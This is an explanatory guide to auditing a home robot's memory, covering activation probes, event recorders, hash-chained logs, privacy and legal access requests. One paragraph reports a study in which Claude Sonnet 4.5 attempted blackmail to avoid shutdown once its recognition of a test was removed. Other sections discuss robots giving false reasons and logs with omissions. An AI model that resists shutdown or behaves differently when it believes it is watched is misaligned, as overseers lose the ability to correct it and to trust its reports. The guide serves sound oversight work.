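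A probe trained on pictures could go wrong in a similar way. If most visitors in the training pictures wore coats, the probe might detect coats rather than visitors. The model has to process clothing to describe a scene, so its activations would contain information about coats even if that information never affected how the robot treated anyone.

Failing to find information is even harder to interpret. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a model has learned a fact about Clara, and that an oracle would report the fact 14% of the time if the model had learned it and never otherwise. If the oracle doesn't report it, the chance falls only to

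0.86 / (0.86 + 1) ≈ 0.46

or 46%. Yes-or-no questions have an additional problem. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen models often answer "no" whatever the question. On one task, this gave an accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing. Yet when the researchers looked at how strongly the oracle leaned towards "yes", a true case scored higher than a false one 83% of the time. The information was there, and the plain answers hid it.

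#### The causal check

To find out whether a model uses what a tool has found, researchers change that part of the activations and watch its behaviour. They can add a direction, remove it, or swap it for another. The details affect what the result means:

- **Adding** a direction shows that it can influence the model. The TalkTuner experiments did this. A strong push may also create a state that never occurs in normal use, so this doesn't show that the model ordinarily relies on the direction.
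- **Removing** a direction is a better test of ordinary use. If the behaviour changes, the model was probably relying on what the researcher took out.
- **Swapping** one concept for another gives a more specific prediction. If "spider" becomes "ant", the answer should be 6 and not just something other than 8.

Pushing the internal state by the same amount in a random direction should have much less effect. If it doesn't, the researcher may only have disrupted the model. The model's performance on tasks that don't need the information should also stay the same.

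Removing a direction from a model's internal state can reveal an influence that its ordinary behaviour doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional office where it could blackmail an executive to avoid a shutdown. It never tried in 180 runs. When they removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it tried in 13 of 180. Recognizing the scenario as a test had evidently been one reason it didn't attempt blackmail.

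### Line 5

A model's activations exist only while it is processing something. If a note about Clara stays in the robot's files and isn't passed to the model, the activations won't reflect it, so examining them can't replace searching the files. A developer should first search the files and the text that the robot's software passes to the language model. If either contains a note about a visitor, line 5 is false and no probe is needed.

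Probes become more useful for information that nobody can read directly. The robot might have further trained its model on household recordings, or it might keep cached activations from earlier conversations, as EgoMem does while it talks to someone it recognizes. To test for this, a developer could recruit volunteers and let half of them visit the robot. With some of the volunteers, the developer trains a probe to tell those the robot has met from those it hasn't. The others come back later for the test, once with the robot's memory intact and once with a copy of the robot that has never met anyone. Here is an invented result:

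| | Probe says "met before": earlier visitors | Probe says "met before": strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with its own memory | 17 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Copy with no memory of the visits | 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The probe recognizes most of the earlier visitors, but only when the robot has its memory. The robot must therefore have kept some information about those people, so its answer of "nothing" is wrong. If the copy without the memory had also scored 17, the probe would have been picking up some other difference between the groups, perhaps that the earlier visitors were more relaxed around the robot.

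This result would not show what the robot had kept, which could be as little as a face template, or whether the robot uses that information. To test whether it does, the developer could remove the probe's direction and see whether the robot starts greeting earlier visitors as strangers. If the probe instead found no difference, line 5 would still be unconfirmed, because a different probe, layer or situation might reveal one.

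### Who can run these tests

All methods that read activations require a copy of the model that the developer can run while saving the numbers inside it. Changing those numbers requires control over the model as it runs. Probes also need labelled cases, and the comparison above needs a way to reset the robot's memory. Chen and colleagues chose an open model for TalkTuner because they needed this access, and Anthropic has it for Claude.

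The owner of a commercial robot will rarely be able to read the language model's activations. The model may run on the manufacturer's servers, and even if it runs inside the robot, the software may not let the owner access it. Cywiński and colleagues note that outside auditors who test a company's models before release also generally see only inputs and outputs. One of the best methods in their experiments, writing the start of the model's answer for it, works without activations but requires more control over the text than a robot's microphone provides.

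A family can ask the manufacturer whether anyone has run such tests on the model in their robot. If the manufacturer says a probe found no trace of visitors, the family should ask how often the same probe detected people the robot was known to have met. Without that figure, they can't tell whether the robot kept no record of visitors or the probe was too weak to detect one.

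## Keeping records that do not depend on the robot's account

A family that can't read its robot's activations can still ask for a log that the robot's language model doesn't write. *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), by Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, argues that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, so that investigators can find out how and why a robot caused an accident. Such an *event recorder* logs the robot's inputs, decisions and actions separately from anything the robot says about them. In UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield argues that the law should require one in every robot.

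### What the recorder logs

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues first built recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and the MiRo, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). They then published a draft standard, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). The standard specifies a log with one record that describes the robot, one that describes the log, and as many records of the robot's operation as the storage can hold.

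The operating records can include the instructions sent to the robot's motors and the resulting movements, readings from touch and distance sensors, battery level, sound clips and camera stills. They can also include the text of people's commands and the robot's replies, and a numbered code for each decision with a reason attached. The draft suggests logging movements and short-range sensors every two seconds, camera stills every ten seconds or less often, and commands whenever somebody gives one.

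Nearly all of these fields are optional. A recorder could comply with the draft and never log a picture, a command or a decision, so a family should ask for a list of the fields their robot logs.

The recorder can run inside the robot's controller, on a separate networked computer, or in its own hardware. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. When the storage is full, each new record overwrites the oldest. The draft requires contact details for the person responsible for the robot. It also specifies the format and timing of records but not who may read them, which is a serious gap for a log that may contain pictures of people at home.

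The reason field also needs care. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) expects a log of the robot's internal ethical reasoning to show investigators exactly why it made a wrong decision. This is plausible for a robot that follows explicit rules, like the care robot with the causal log. But if a language model writes the reason, the log preserves another statement that might not reflect why the robot made the decision.

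### Staged accidents

RoboTIPS, the project behind the recorder, staged accidents with volunteers and had other volunteers investigate them to test whether such a log helps. It ran a pilot with a Pepper care robot in April 2022. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a later staged accident involving a powered frame that helps the wearer lift things.

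In the story, a warehouse worker called Paul wears the exoskeleton and gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and says Paul pushed him. Paul goes back to work alone, and a box falls on his face. He says the exoskeleton stopped responding, but a manager thinks he was too upset to control it. The two investigators hadn't seen the script. They interviewed everyone and then read the log, which held 12 values for each second.

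At the time of Paul's accident, every value had dropped to zero. The investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power, and they were right, because the script called for disconnecting the power.

They had much less success with the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement by the exoskeleton, which suggested that Paul hadn't pushed Mike. But an unplanned fault had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the log that day, so they couldn't be confident of this. They recommended an alarm to tell the wearer when those sensors fail. A home robot could likewise warn residents when part of its log stops, since otherwise they might not discover the gap until they need the data.

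### IEEE 7001

The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, has published a standard that sets out how much of this a robot should provide (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, IEEE 7001-2021). IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* lists the five groups the standard serves: users, the wider public, people who certify systems, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal or administrative cases. Each group has its own scale of five levels.

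*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives a shortened version of two of the scales as they apply to robots. This version comes from the draft, so the final wording may differ.

| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records and plays back the scene around the robot |
| 2 | An interactive visualization or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
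| 3 | An answer to "Why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format, including high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "What would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualizing the log |

To reach level 3 for users, a home robot would have to explain its last action on request, in speech or on a screen. The robot that gave line 6, "I stayed in the hall because Ben asked for quiet", appears to do this. The draft defines transparency as honest information about causes, so a false reason shouldn't count, but someone would have to find out it was false.

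Level 4 for investigators would let them do that. The robot would have to log what its sensors detected at the living-room door, what Ben said, when it decided to wait, and why. But the scales are independent, so a robot can reach level 3 for users without keeping any log.

A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for a single group. A robot could therefore comply with nothing more than a good manual, so a buyer should ask for its level in each group. The draft recommends choosing the levels through an ethical risk assessment, for example under the British standard BS 8611, which *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes as a set of 20 ethical hazards and risks. In one worked example, a fictional maker of cleaning robots stops at level 3 for investigators because its robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. A home robot with a memory and a language model fits neither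 description, so level 4 would suit it better.

### Making changes to the log visible

Every record in the draft recorder standard ends with a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents. The checksum catches accidental damage, but anyone who edits a record on purpose can calculate a new one. A *hash chain* makes such edits harder to hide. A hash is also a short code calculated from data, and each entry in the chain includes the hash of the entry before it. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, which Schneier and Kelsey adapted to protect logs on computers that an attacker might take over.

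The recorder does the following:

1. It writes down the time and the event.
2. It adds the hash of the previous entry.
3. It calculates a hash of the result, for the next entry to include.
4. At regular intervals, it sends the latest hash to a place that nobody who can edit the log controls.

Real systems typically use a function called SHA-256, which is too long to work through by hand. A toy version shows the principle. Write each entry as a number x, made up of the time followed by a code for the event, and calculate

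hᵢ = (xᵢ + 10 × hᵢ₋₁) mod 997

where hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash (0 for the first entry) and "mod 997" means the remainder after dividing by 997. Here is an invented log of the evening in the hall:

| Entry | Event | x | x + 10 × previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19:02, door blocked, robot stops in the hall | 19021 | 19021 | 78 |
| 2 | 19:05, Ben asks for quiet | 19052 | 19832 | 889 |
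| 3 | 19:20, door clear, robot enters the living room | 19203 | 28093 | 177 |

The robot stopped three minutes before Ben spoke, so his request can't be why it stopped. The request might have been a reason to stay outside, but the robot went in once the door was clear, and nothing in the log suggests that Ben had changed his mind. This is strong evidence against line 6, and the family gets it without running 80 trials, though they would still need trials to find out whether the request had any effect.

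Someone who wants line 6 to look true could swap the two events, so that Ben asks for quiet at 19:02 and the robot stops at 19:05. Entry 1 would become 19022, which has a hash of 79, but the log has 78. The forger could hide this by recalculating all three hashes as 79, 898 and 267, which would make the log consistent again. But if the recorder sent the original final hash, 177, to Anna's phone that evening, it won't match the new one, 267, which reveals the forgery.

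The toy function has only 997 possible results, so a patient forger could find a false entry that still led to 177. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find such an entry for it.

#### What a matching hash proves

If the hash on Anna's phone matches the log, nobody has changed the entries it covers since the recorder sent it. Later entries are not protected until the recorder sends another hash, so sending one each night leaves up to a day's entries open to alteration.

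The outside copy is essential. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a chain for software agents by editing or deleting entries at ten positions in a log. The chain alone exposed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last entry, because no later entry contained that entry's hash. Their full system combines entries into batches and publishes a hash for each batch on a public blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 for 100,000 events. They recommend this for organizations that haven't agreed on a neutral third party. A family could send the hash to a relative instead.

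The manufacturer shouldn't keep both the log and the hashes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log an operator keeps in its own systems may reveal tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the operator.

#### What it doesn't prove

A matching hash doesn't show that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. If a sensor misidentifies a curtain as a chair and the recorder logs "door blocked", the hash chain will protect that error just as it would a correct reading.

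A hash chain also doesn't show that the log is complete. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with a *harness*, the program that runs a software agent and usually writes its log. They made the harness leave the model's reply out of the log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. All 28 logs passed the hash chain check, because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

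Records can also have gaps without any interference. In the same study, a widely used harness called SWE-agent saved incomplete logs in 19 of 28 runs with one model. For example, when the model made several requests at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Each log looked orderly, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had a second log.

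### A second record

That second log came from outside the harness and recorded what passed between the harness and the model. Dai and colleagues compared the two logs and detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. People and AI models that read only one log did much worse. On another set of altered records, majority votes among three human readers caught 37% of the alterations. The agents were working on computer code, so the percentages don't carry over to homes, but a robot's log could have the same weakness if a single program writes all of it.

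A home already has other devices that could provide a second record. A router logs connections, a smart lock logs when the front door opens, and a motion sensor may show that somebody was in the kitchen at 07:40. None of them records why the robot did anything, but each can reveal an event missing from the robot's log.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) recommends deciding how to judge a claim before looking at any records. The checker writes down the exact rule, the actions and dates it covers, which records would settle it, who writes those records, and what would count as a pass or a failure. "I will not share this outside the household" is too vague to check this way, so the family could test a stricter claim, such as "From 1 to 7 October, the robot connected only to the manufacturer's update server."

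One connection to any other address in that week would disprove the claim. To support it, the family would need a router log covering the whole week and would have to know that the robot had no other route to the internet, such as a mobile connection. Zhao and colleagues show that the robot's own log can't support the claim, however well a hash chain protects it, because the log would look the same if a connection had been left out.

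The two records may also disagree without showing why. In one of Zhao and colleagues' invented cases, an agent's log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail server shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the same account. The researchers call the case "undecidable" until another record shows who sent the email. A family that finds an unexplained connection should likewise rule out other devices before concluding that the robot made it.

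### Linking each line to its evidence

A good log is of little use if nobody can find the entry behind a line in the summary. Each line should therefore include a provenance link, which gives the number and hash of every log entry it relies on. For four of the eight lines, the links might lead here:

| Line | Where the link leads | What the checker can see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anna was in the kitchen | The sighting at 07:40 | The camera still, the face score and the position |
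| 2. Ben takes blood-pressure tablets | Tuesday's remark | The recording and how confidently the software identified the voice |
| 5. Nothing about visitors | A record of the search | Which files and indexes the software searched, and for what |
| 6. Stayed in the hall | Entries 1 to 3 above | The order of events |

No single entry supports line 5, so its link has to show how thorough the search was. If the link shows that the software searched only the written notes for the word "visitor", a checker can see that it could have missed Clara.

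The program that retrieves the entries should attach the links, because the language model could invent an entry number. Including the hash lets the checker notice if somebody has changed the entry since the robot wrote the line.

Even with a correct link, someone has to judge whether the entry supports the sentence. The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built logs hashes of the material an agent consulted but leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid logging it. A robot with a similar recorder could show which remark it had retrieved before it wrote line 2, but not how it turned "the blood-pressure tablets" into "Ben takes blood-pressure tablets".

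### Checks from outside the robot

Some checks don't need the robot's log. In September 2025, researchers examined what the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, was sending over the internet. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports that every 300 seconds it sent data about its physical state, its operating status and the conditions around it to servers in China, without the user's awareness or consent.

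A companion paper, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), reports that the robot connected within five seconds of starting up. The researchers also found channels in its software for continuous sound capture and for streaming video, but their limited inspection couldn't confirm that anyone used these for surveillance. The reports on the robot's condition are therefore well documented, but the evidence doesn't show that recordings of people left the robot. A later software update may have changed what it sends.

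A robot that sends a report every 300 seconds sends 288 a day. A router log that records traffic minute by minute could reveal this regular pattern, even if encryption hid the contents.

A technician can also copy the robot's storage and examine the copy. Image and sound files are easy to recognize, and a text search may find the purple teapot or another planted fact. A robot that fills tens of gigabytes a day is probably keeping video, even if video is missing from its summary. Face templates and search indexes are harder to identify without the manufacturer's help, and encryption may make the whole copy unreadable. Searching the robot also won't find files on the manufacturer's servers.

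An independent auditor with access to the log can test whether it is complete. The auditor writes a script of 20 events, such as people entering rooms and giving commands, has volunteers act it out, and looks for each event in the log. If all 20 are there, Wilson's method gives a 95% interval of about 84% to 100% for the share of such events that the recorder captures. The auditor should include some events in poor light or out of earshot, because a recorder that captures everything in an orderly demonstration may still miss much of what happens in a family home.

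### When the log becomes surveillance

A family that wants to know what its robot has recorded may not want a second device that records even more. Winfield, Booth and colleagues acknowledge that transparency can conflict with privacy. In their example, explaining a talking teddy bear's behaviour could reveal personal information about the child who owns it. One question RoboTIPS set out to answer was how much of people's interaction with robots needs logging.

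Much less than everything, to judge by the amounts of data involved. Video at 5 Mbit/s, a moderate quality, takes up

5,000,000 × 86,400 / 8 = 54,000,000,000 bytes

or 54 GB a day. Here is how that compares with two smaller records:

| Record | Data per day | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous video | 54 GB | Anything out of view |
| A camera still every 10 seconds | 2.7 GB | Brief events, such as someone passing the door |
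| An event log with an entry every 2 seconds | 22 MB | Any way to see whether a face match was right |

The second row uses 307,200 bytes per picture, the size in the draft recorder standard's example. The third uses 512 bytes per entry, which Bindschaedler and colleagues measured for software agents, so a robot's entries could be larger.

The event log is about 2,400 times smaller than the video and would be enough to check line 6, but it can still be a privacy risk. In Wang and Srivastava's simulated homes, a list of who was in which room was enough to show that one person was at home for ten days in a row. A year of the event log would take only about 8 GB, and it could reveal when everyone sleeps, who visits and who has stopped eating with the others.

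A family can reduce the risk in several ways, though each makes some later check harder.

**Local storage** keeps the log in the home and away from the manufacturer, but whoever controls the device could read the log to monitor others in the home or wipe it after an argument. A fire or a factory reset could also destroy it. Sending only the hashes elsewhere makes secret edits detectable, but it can't restore a lost log. The recorder should add a random number to each entry before calculating the hash. Otherwise, someone who had the hashes and knew the format could test guesses such as "Ben asks for quiet" until one matched.

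Short retention limits how much anyone can learn from a stolen or misused log. A 64 GB card would hold about 28 hours of the video or nearly eight years of the event log, so the family has to choose a time limit for the log instead of waiting for the card to fill. Once log entries are deleted, the robot's notes may outlast their evidence, as general statements can in ARMAR-7's memory. The robot could delete such a note when its evidence expires, or mark it as no longer checkable. Residents also need a way to pause deletion during a disagreement, or the entry they need may expire before they settle it.

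**Redaction** removes the contents of an entry but leaves its place in the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system whose chain uses hashes of the contents, so the software can wipe the contents and the log still passes its checks. After a redaction, a checker can confirm that something happened at 19:05 but not that Ben asked for quiet. The time alone can be revealing, for example if the robot logs an entry whenever somebody opens the medicine cabinet.

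**Split access** lets an auditor read some entries without seeing the rest. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive just those three keys. But whoever hands out the keys also chooses which entries the auditor sees, and might leave out the one that contradicts the robot. To prevent this, the family and the auditor should agree on a time period in advance and open every entry in it. The method also depends on cooperation, because the system derives each batch's keys from a single master key, and anyone who obtains it can read the whole batch.

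The family could also require two people, such as Anna and Ben, to unlock the log together. That would stop either of them from secretly reading about the other, but it would also let Ben block a check that Anna wanted. Clara would have no key, although the log might contain her face and everything she said on Sunday.

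## Legal rights to see what a robot has recorded

Much of what a home robot records may be on the manufacturer's servers, where residents can't check it through household logs or a router. In the European Union, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to obtain the data an organization holds about them. Dash and colleagues studied donated ChatGPT notes that came from requests of this kind.

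### What Ben can ask for

Ben sends his request to the *controller*, the person or organization that decides why and how to use the data. For a home robot this will often be the manufacturer. The controller has to confirm whether it is using data about him and, if so, provide a copy along with some information about it:

- what it uses the data for
- who has received the data or will receive it
- how long it plans to keep the data, or how it decides
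- where the data came from, if not from Ben
- whether it makes certain automated decisions about him, and how

In 2023, two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for manufacturers to withhold two of these items. In a case about an Austrian credit agency, the court ruled that a copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data, so the manufacturer can't answer with another summary. In *Österreichische Post*, it ruled that people can normally insist on the names of the recipients, so a manufacturer that knows which cloud partners received the data normally can't just answer "our cloud partners".

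The controller has one month to answer. It can take two more months if the request is complex or it has received many requests, but it must tell Ben about the extension within the first month. If a request arrives on 5 October, the answer is due by 5 November, or by 5 January with the extension. The first copy is normally free, and Ben doesn't have to say why he wants it.

A robot can delete raw observations within minutes, as ARMAR-7 does, so they may be gone long before a month has passed. The manufacturer can't hand over data that its software has already deleted. Ben should therefore ask early and request that the company pause routine deletion of his data until it has answered.

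The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives the robot's owner or renter a second legal way to see its data. The Act covers data that a connected product generates in use, such as its movements and battery readings, but not conclusions the manufacturer has derived from that data. Ben has to use the GDPR to see a conclusion such as "Ben is anxious about work".

### Guesses and explanations

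Under the test the Court set out in *Nowak* (2017), the note about Ben's anxiety is his personal data whether or not it is true, although a manufacturer might object that it is only the software's opinion. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The Court ruled that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data, because the term includes opinions and assessments if they relate to a person through their content, purpose or effect.

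The examiner's comments were also information about the examiner. Similarly, if Anna told a home robot that Ben was anxious, Ben is entitled to ask where that information came from, and Anna may not have expected him to find out that it came from her.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The company might satisfy this by telling her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual test of line 6. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the disputed information to the data protection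 authority or a court, which then decides how much she can see.

This right covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. It won't help with line 6 itself, because waiting in a hall isn't such an effect. If a care company's software used the robot's records to cut Ben's home visits without any human involvement, he would have a much stronger case.

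### When the household is exempt

The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities. *Ryneš* (2014), decided under the earlier law with the same exemption, shows a limit of this exemption. After attacks on his house, František Ryneš installed a camera that filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. The recordings helped the police identify two suspects, one of whom challenged the filming. The Court ruled that the law applied because a camera pointing outwards and covering even part of a public space isn't a purely household activity, but it didn't say that such filming is always illegal.

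The exemption probably covers a robot that stays indoors and films the family, but not one that films the pavement from a window or follows someone to the garden gate. Posting a clip of Clara on a public website would also take the family outside the exemption.

The exemption protects the family but not the manufacturer, which has to answer requests about any recordings it handles on its servers for its own purposes, even if the family doesn't. If everything stays on the robot and the manufacturer can't access it, Clara may have nobody to send a GDPR request to. Local storage protects her from the company but also makes her more dependent on the family's goodwill.

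A robot that records a paid carer's whole shift is much harder to call a household matter than one that records Clara having coffee. Guidelines on video devices from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, suggest considering whether the person filming has a personal relationship with the person filmed, whether the scale of the filming suggests professional activity, and how the filming might harm the person filmed.

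### People without an account

| Person | Whom to ask | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Clara, a visitor | The manufacturer, and the family if the exemption doesn't apply | No account under which to search |
| A child | The manufacturer, usually through a parent | The child may not want a parent to read everything |
| A carer | Her employer, if it uses the robot's records, and the manufacturer | Her records are mixed with a client's health data |

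Clara's rights don't depend on having an account. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on voice assistants tell companies to let unregistered users exercise their rights too. But her data can be hard to find. A manufacturer can decline her request if it shows that it can't identify her, unless she supplies information that makes identification possible.

A passport may not help Clara much if the robot has stored only a template of her face and not her name. She could instead give the address, date and hours of her visit, and ask Anna to confirm them. The company might ask for a photograph to compare with its templates. The photograph would be another sensitive record, so Clara should ask the company to use it only for the search and then delete it. A loose match could also bring up her sister's data.

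Weak identity checks can let someone obtain another person's data. In a 2019 experiment, the researcher James Pavur wrote to companies in the name of his partner, Casey Knerr, with her agreement. About a quarter of the 83 companies known to hold data about her supplied some of it without checking who was asking. In 2018, the German magazine *c't* reported that Amazon had answered one man's request with about 1,700 voice recordings of a stranger. The magazine's reporters could identify the stranger by listening to them.

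Answering a valid request can still expose other people. Sunday's recording contains Clara, Anna and Ben, and a copy for one of them mustn't adversely affect the rights of the other two. This is a reason to blur faces or cut voices, but not to refuse the whole request. Even after this editing, other details can identify someone. If the reply gives the source of a note as "remark in the kitchen, Tuesday 18:10", Ben will know whether Anna made the remark.

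The right to access a child's data belongs to the child, although a parent usually exercises it for a young child. The GDPR sets no age at which a child must make the request alone, so the age depends on national law and the child's maturity. A 15-year-old who has confided in the robot has good reason to care whether the reply goes to a parent.

Carers can use access requests to defend themselves at work. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, reports that Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their employment rights. Similarly, if a family accuses a carer of arriving late, she could request the robot's log, though the copy she receives shouldn't include her client's medical details.

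### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus, but they weren't law as of late November 2026. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October, and negotiations can begin once the European Parliament adopts its own. Until a final text takes effect, Article 15 applies as described above.

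The Council's version would make it easier to reject some requests. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that a company could treat a request as excessive if it can show "an abusive intention", for example when someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. One careful request from each member of a family would fall far short of that. Turki is more worried about employees and cites a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken their data rights.

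People disagree about whether the Council would also narrow the definition of personal data. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital-rights network EDRi welcomed an early Council draft that dropped the Commission's changes to the definition. Lewis Silkin reports that the October text keeps the definition and adds a clause on pseudonymized data, in which a code replaces a name. The same data could then be personal for the company that has the key but not for an independent recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. The privacy group noyb thinks the clause would regularly put user IDs and similar codes outside the GDPR, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*.

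The argument matters most to the family when the manufacturer sends data to another company. Suppose it sends voice clips, labelled only with a device number, to a firm that improves speech recognition. Under the Council's clause, that firm might be able to tell Ben that it holds no personal data about him. He could still ask the manufacturer, which knows whose device it is.

### Logging duties in the EU

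The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires "high-risk" systems to log events automatically and the companies responsible to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Unlike IEEE 7001, it is binding. But the EU postponed these duties through Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This regulation is separate from the GDPR proposal, despite the similar name.

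| Applies from | Duty | Robots it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Tell people they are dealing with an AI system | Robots that interact with people, unless it is obvious |
| 20 January 2027 | Record certain safety decisions | Machinery with self-evolving safety software |
| 2 December 2027 | Log events automatically | Robots with a listed high-risk use, such as emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | Log events automatically | Robots in which AI makes another regulated product high-risk, such as some medical devices |

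Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the two later dates. Systems on the market before their date have a grace period that generally lasts until their design changes significantly.

An ordinary home robot isn't automatically high-risk. If the robot in line 3 inferred Ben's anxiety from the sound of his voice, it was recognizing emotion from biometric data, which is on the high-risk list, but inferring it from his words probably doesn't count as that. Software that identifies people at a distance without their active involvement is also on the list, though it's debatable whether this includes a robot greeting residents in their own home.

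According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to robots that count as machinery, and the Commission must write those requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 with no transition period, according to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026). For machines with self-evolving behaviour, it requires a record of the safety-related decisions made by safety software, kept for a year. It also requires a log of interventions and of new safety-software versions, kept for five years. These records are meant to show the authorities that the machine complies, so the regulation gives a family no new right to read them. Article 15 of the GDPR should still apply to any personal data they contain. The regulation excludes many household appliances for domestic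 use, so it may not cover every home robot. It more clearly covers a lifting robot in a care home.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* warns of a gap until 2028, giving the example of a forklift whose AI fails to brake for a worker and leaves no record that could show why. The gap may be smaller than the article suggests if the braking software counts as self-evolving, because a record of its safety decisions would then be compulsory. The warning is more convincing if the manufacturer locked the software's behaviour before delivery.

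These logs don't have to show why a robot wrote "Ben takes blood-pressure tablets" unless the system that wrote it is itself high-risk. Most of the duties concern physical safety, but a false note about someone's medicine can do harm even if the robot doesn't move.

### California

In the United States, access rights depend largely on the state. California's Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to know what information a business has collected about them, including the specific pieces. The business has 45 days to answer and can extend this once by another 45. The law covers only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $26.6 million, so a small robot start-up may not have to answer.

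California takes a position similar to *Nowak*. Its law lists inferences used to build a profile of someone as personal information, and in 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that businesses must disclose the inferences they generate themselves. Ben could therefore ask for the note about his anxiety whether he was in Los Angeles or Vienna.

He would not get his face template. California's regulations forbid businesses from sending unique biometric data in response to a request, because a thief who impersonated him could misuse it. The business must still tell him that it has collected such data, which would show that line 4, "I keep no images of faces", leaves something out. A separate federal law lets parents review what an online service has collected from a child under 13.

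### China's planned standards

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots, with comments open from 3 to 9 December. In *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, 周 and 张 (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua that the standard would require informed consent, automatic protection in private settings, encrypted storage of biometric data, deletion within set time limits, and irreversible destruction of a robot's data when the robot is scrapped. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) also lists deletion at the user's request.

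These rules are planned but not yet drafted. N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026) reports that officials asked for views on starting the work, and that each standard then has 18 months for drafting. A project approved in December 2026 would have until about June 2028. The drafters of the ethics standard include Unitree, whose G1 robot was found sending status reports to servers in China.

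None of the reported terms entitles people to a copy of what a robot has recorded, but China's Personal Information Protection Law already gives people a general right to consult and copy their data. The eight other standards in the package may be more relevant to logs, since ABC Color lists recording systems among the subjects they cover.

### A model request

Ben could send this to the manufacturer's data protection officer:

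> I live with one of your home robots (serial number …). Under Article 15 of the GDPR, please confirm whether you hold personal data about me and send me a copy, including data other companies hold for you and data on the robot that you can access. Please include written notes and their earlier versions, images, sound, positions, face and voice templates, search-index entries, event logs, and any opinions or guesses about me. I know of two notes, "Ben takes blood-pressure tablets" and "Ben is anxious about work". Please give the date and source of every note, and tell me what you use my data for, how long you keep each kind, and the name of everyone who has received it. If you make automated decisions that significantly affect me, please explain how you reached them and how different data would have changed them. If you withhold or have deleted anything, please tell me what kind of data it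 was and why. Please suspend routine deletion of my data until you have answered, and reply to me at the address below, not through the robot or our shared app.

Anna should send her own. Clara can replace the first sentence with "I visited a home with one of your robots on Sunday 4 October, between 15:00 and 17:00", and add the address.

### What the answer may still leave out

The company's reply is better evidence than the robot's list because the company has legal duties. But an employee may have produced the reply using the same export button that fills the settings page. If it contains only the same eight lines, Ben should ask which systems the company searched.

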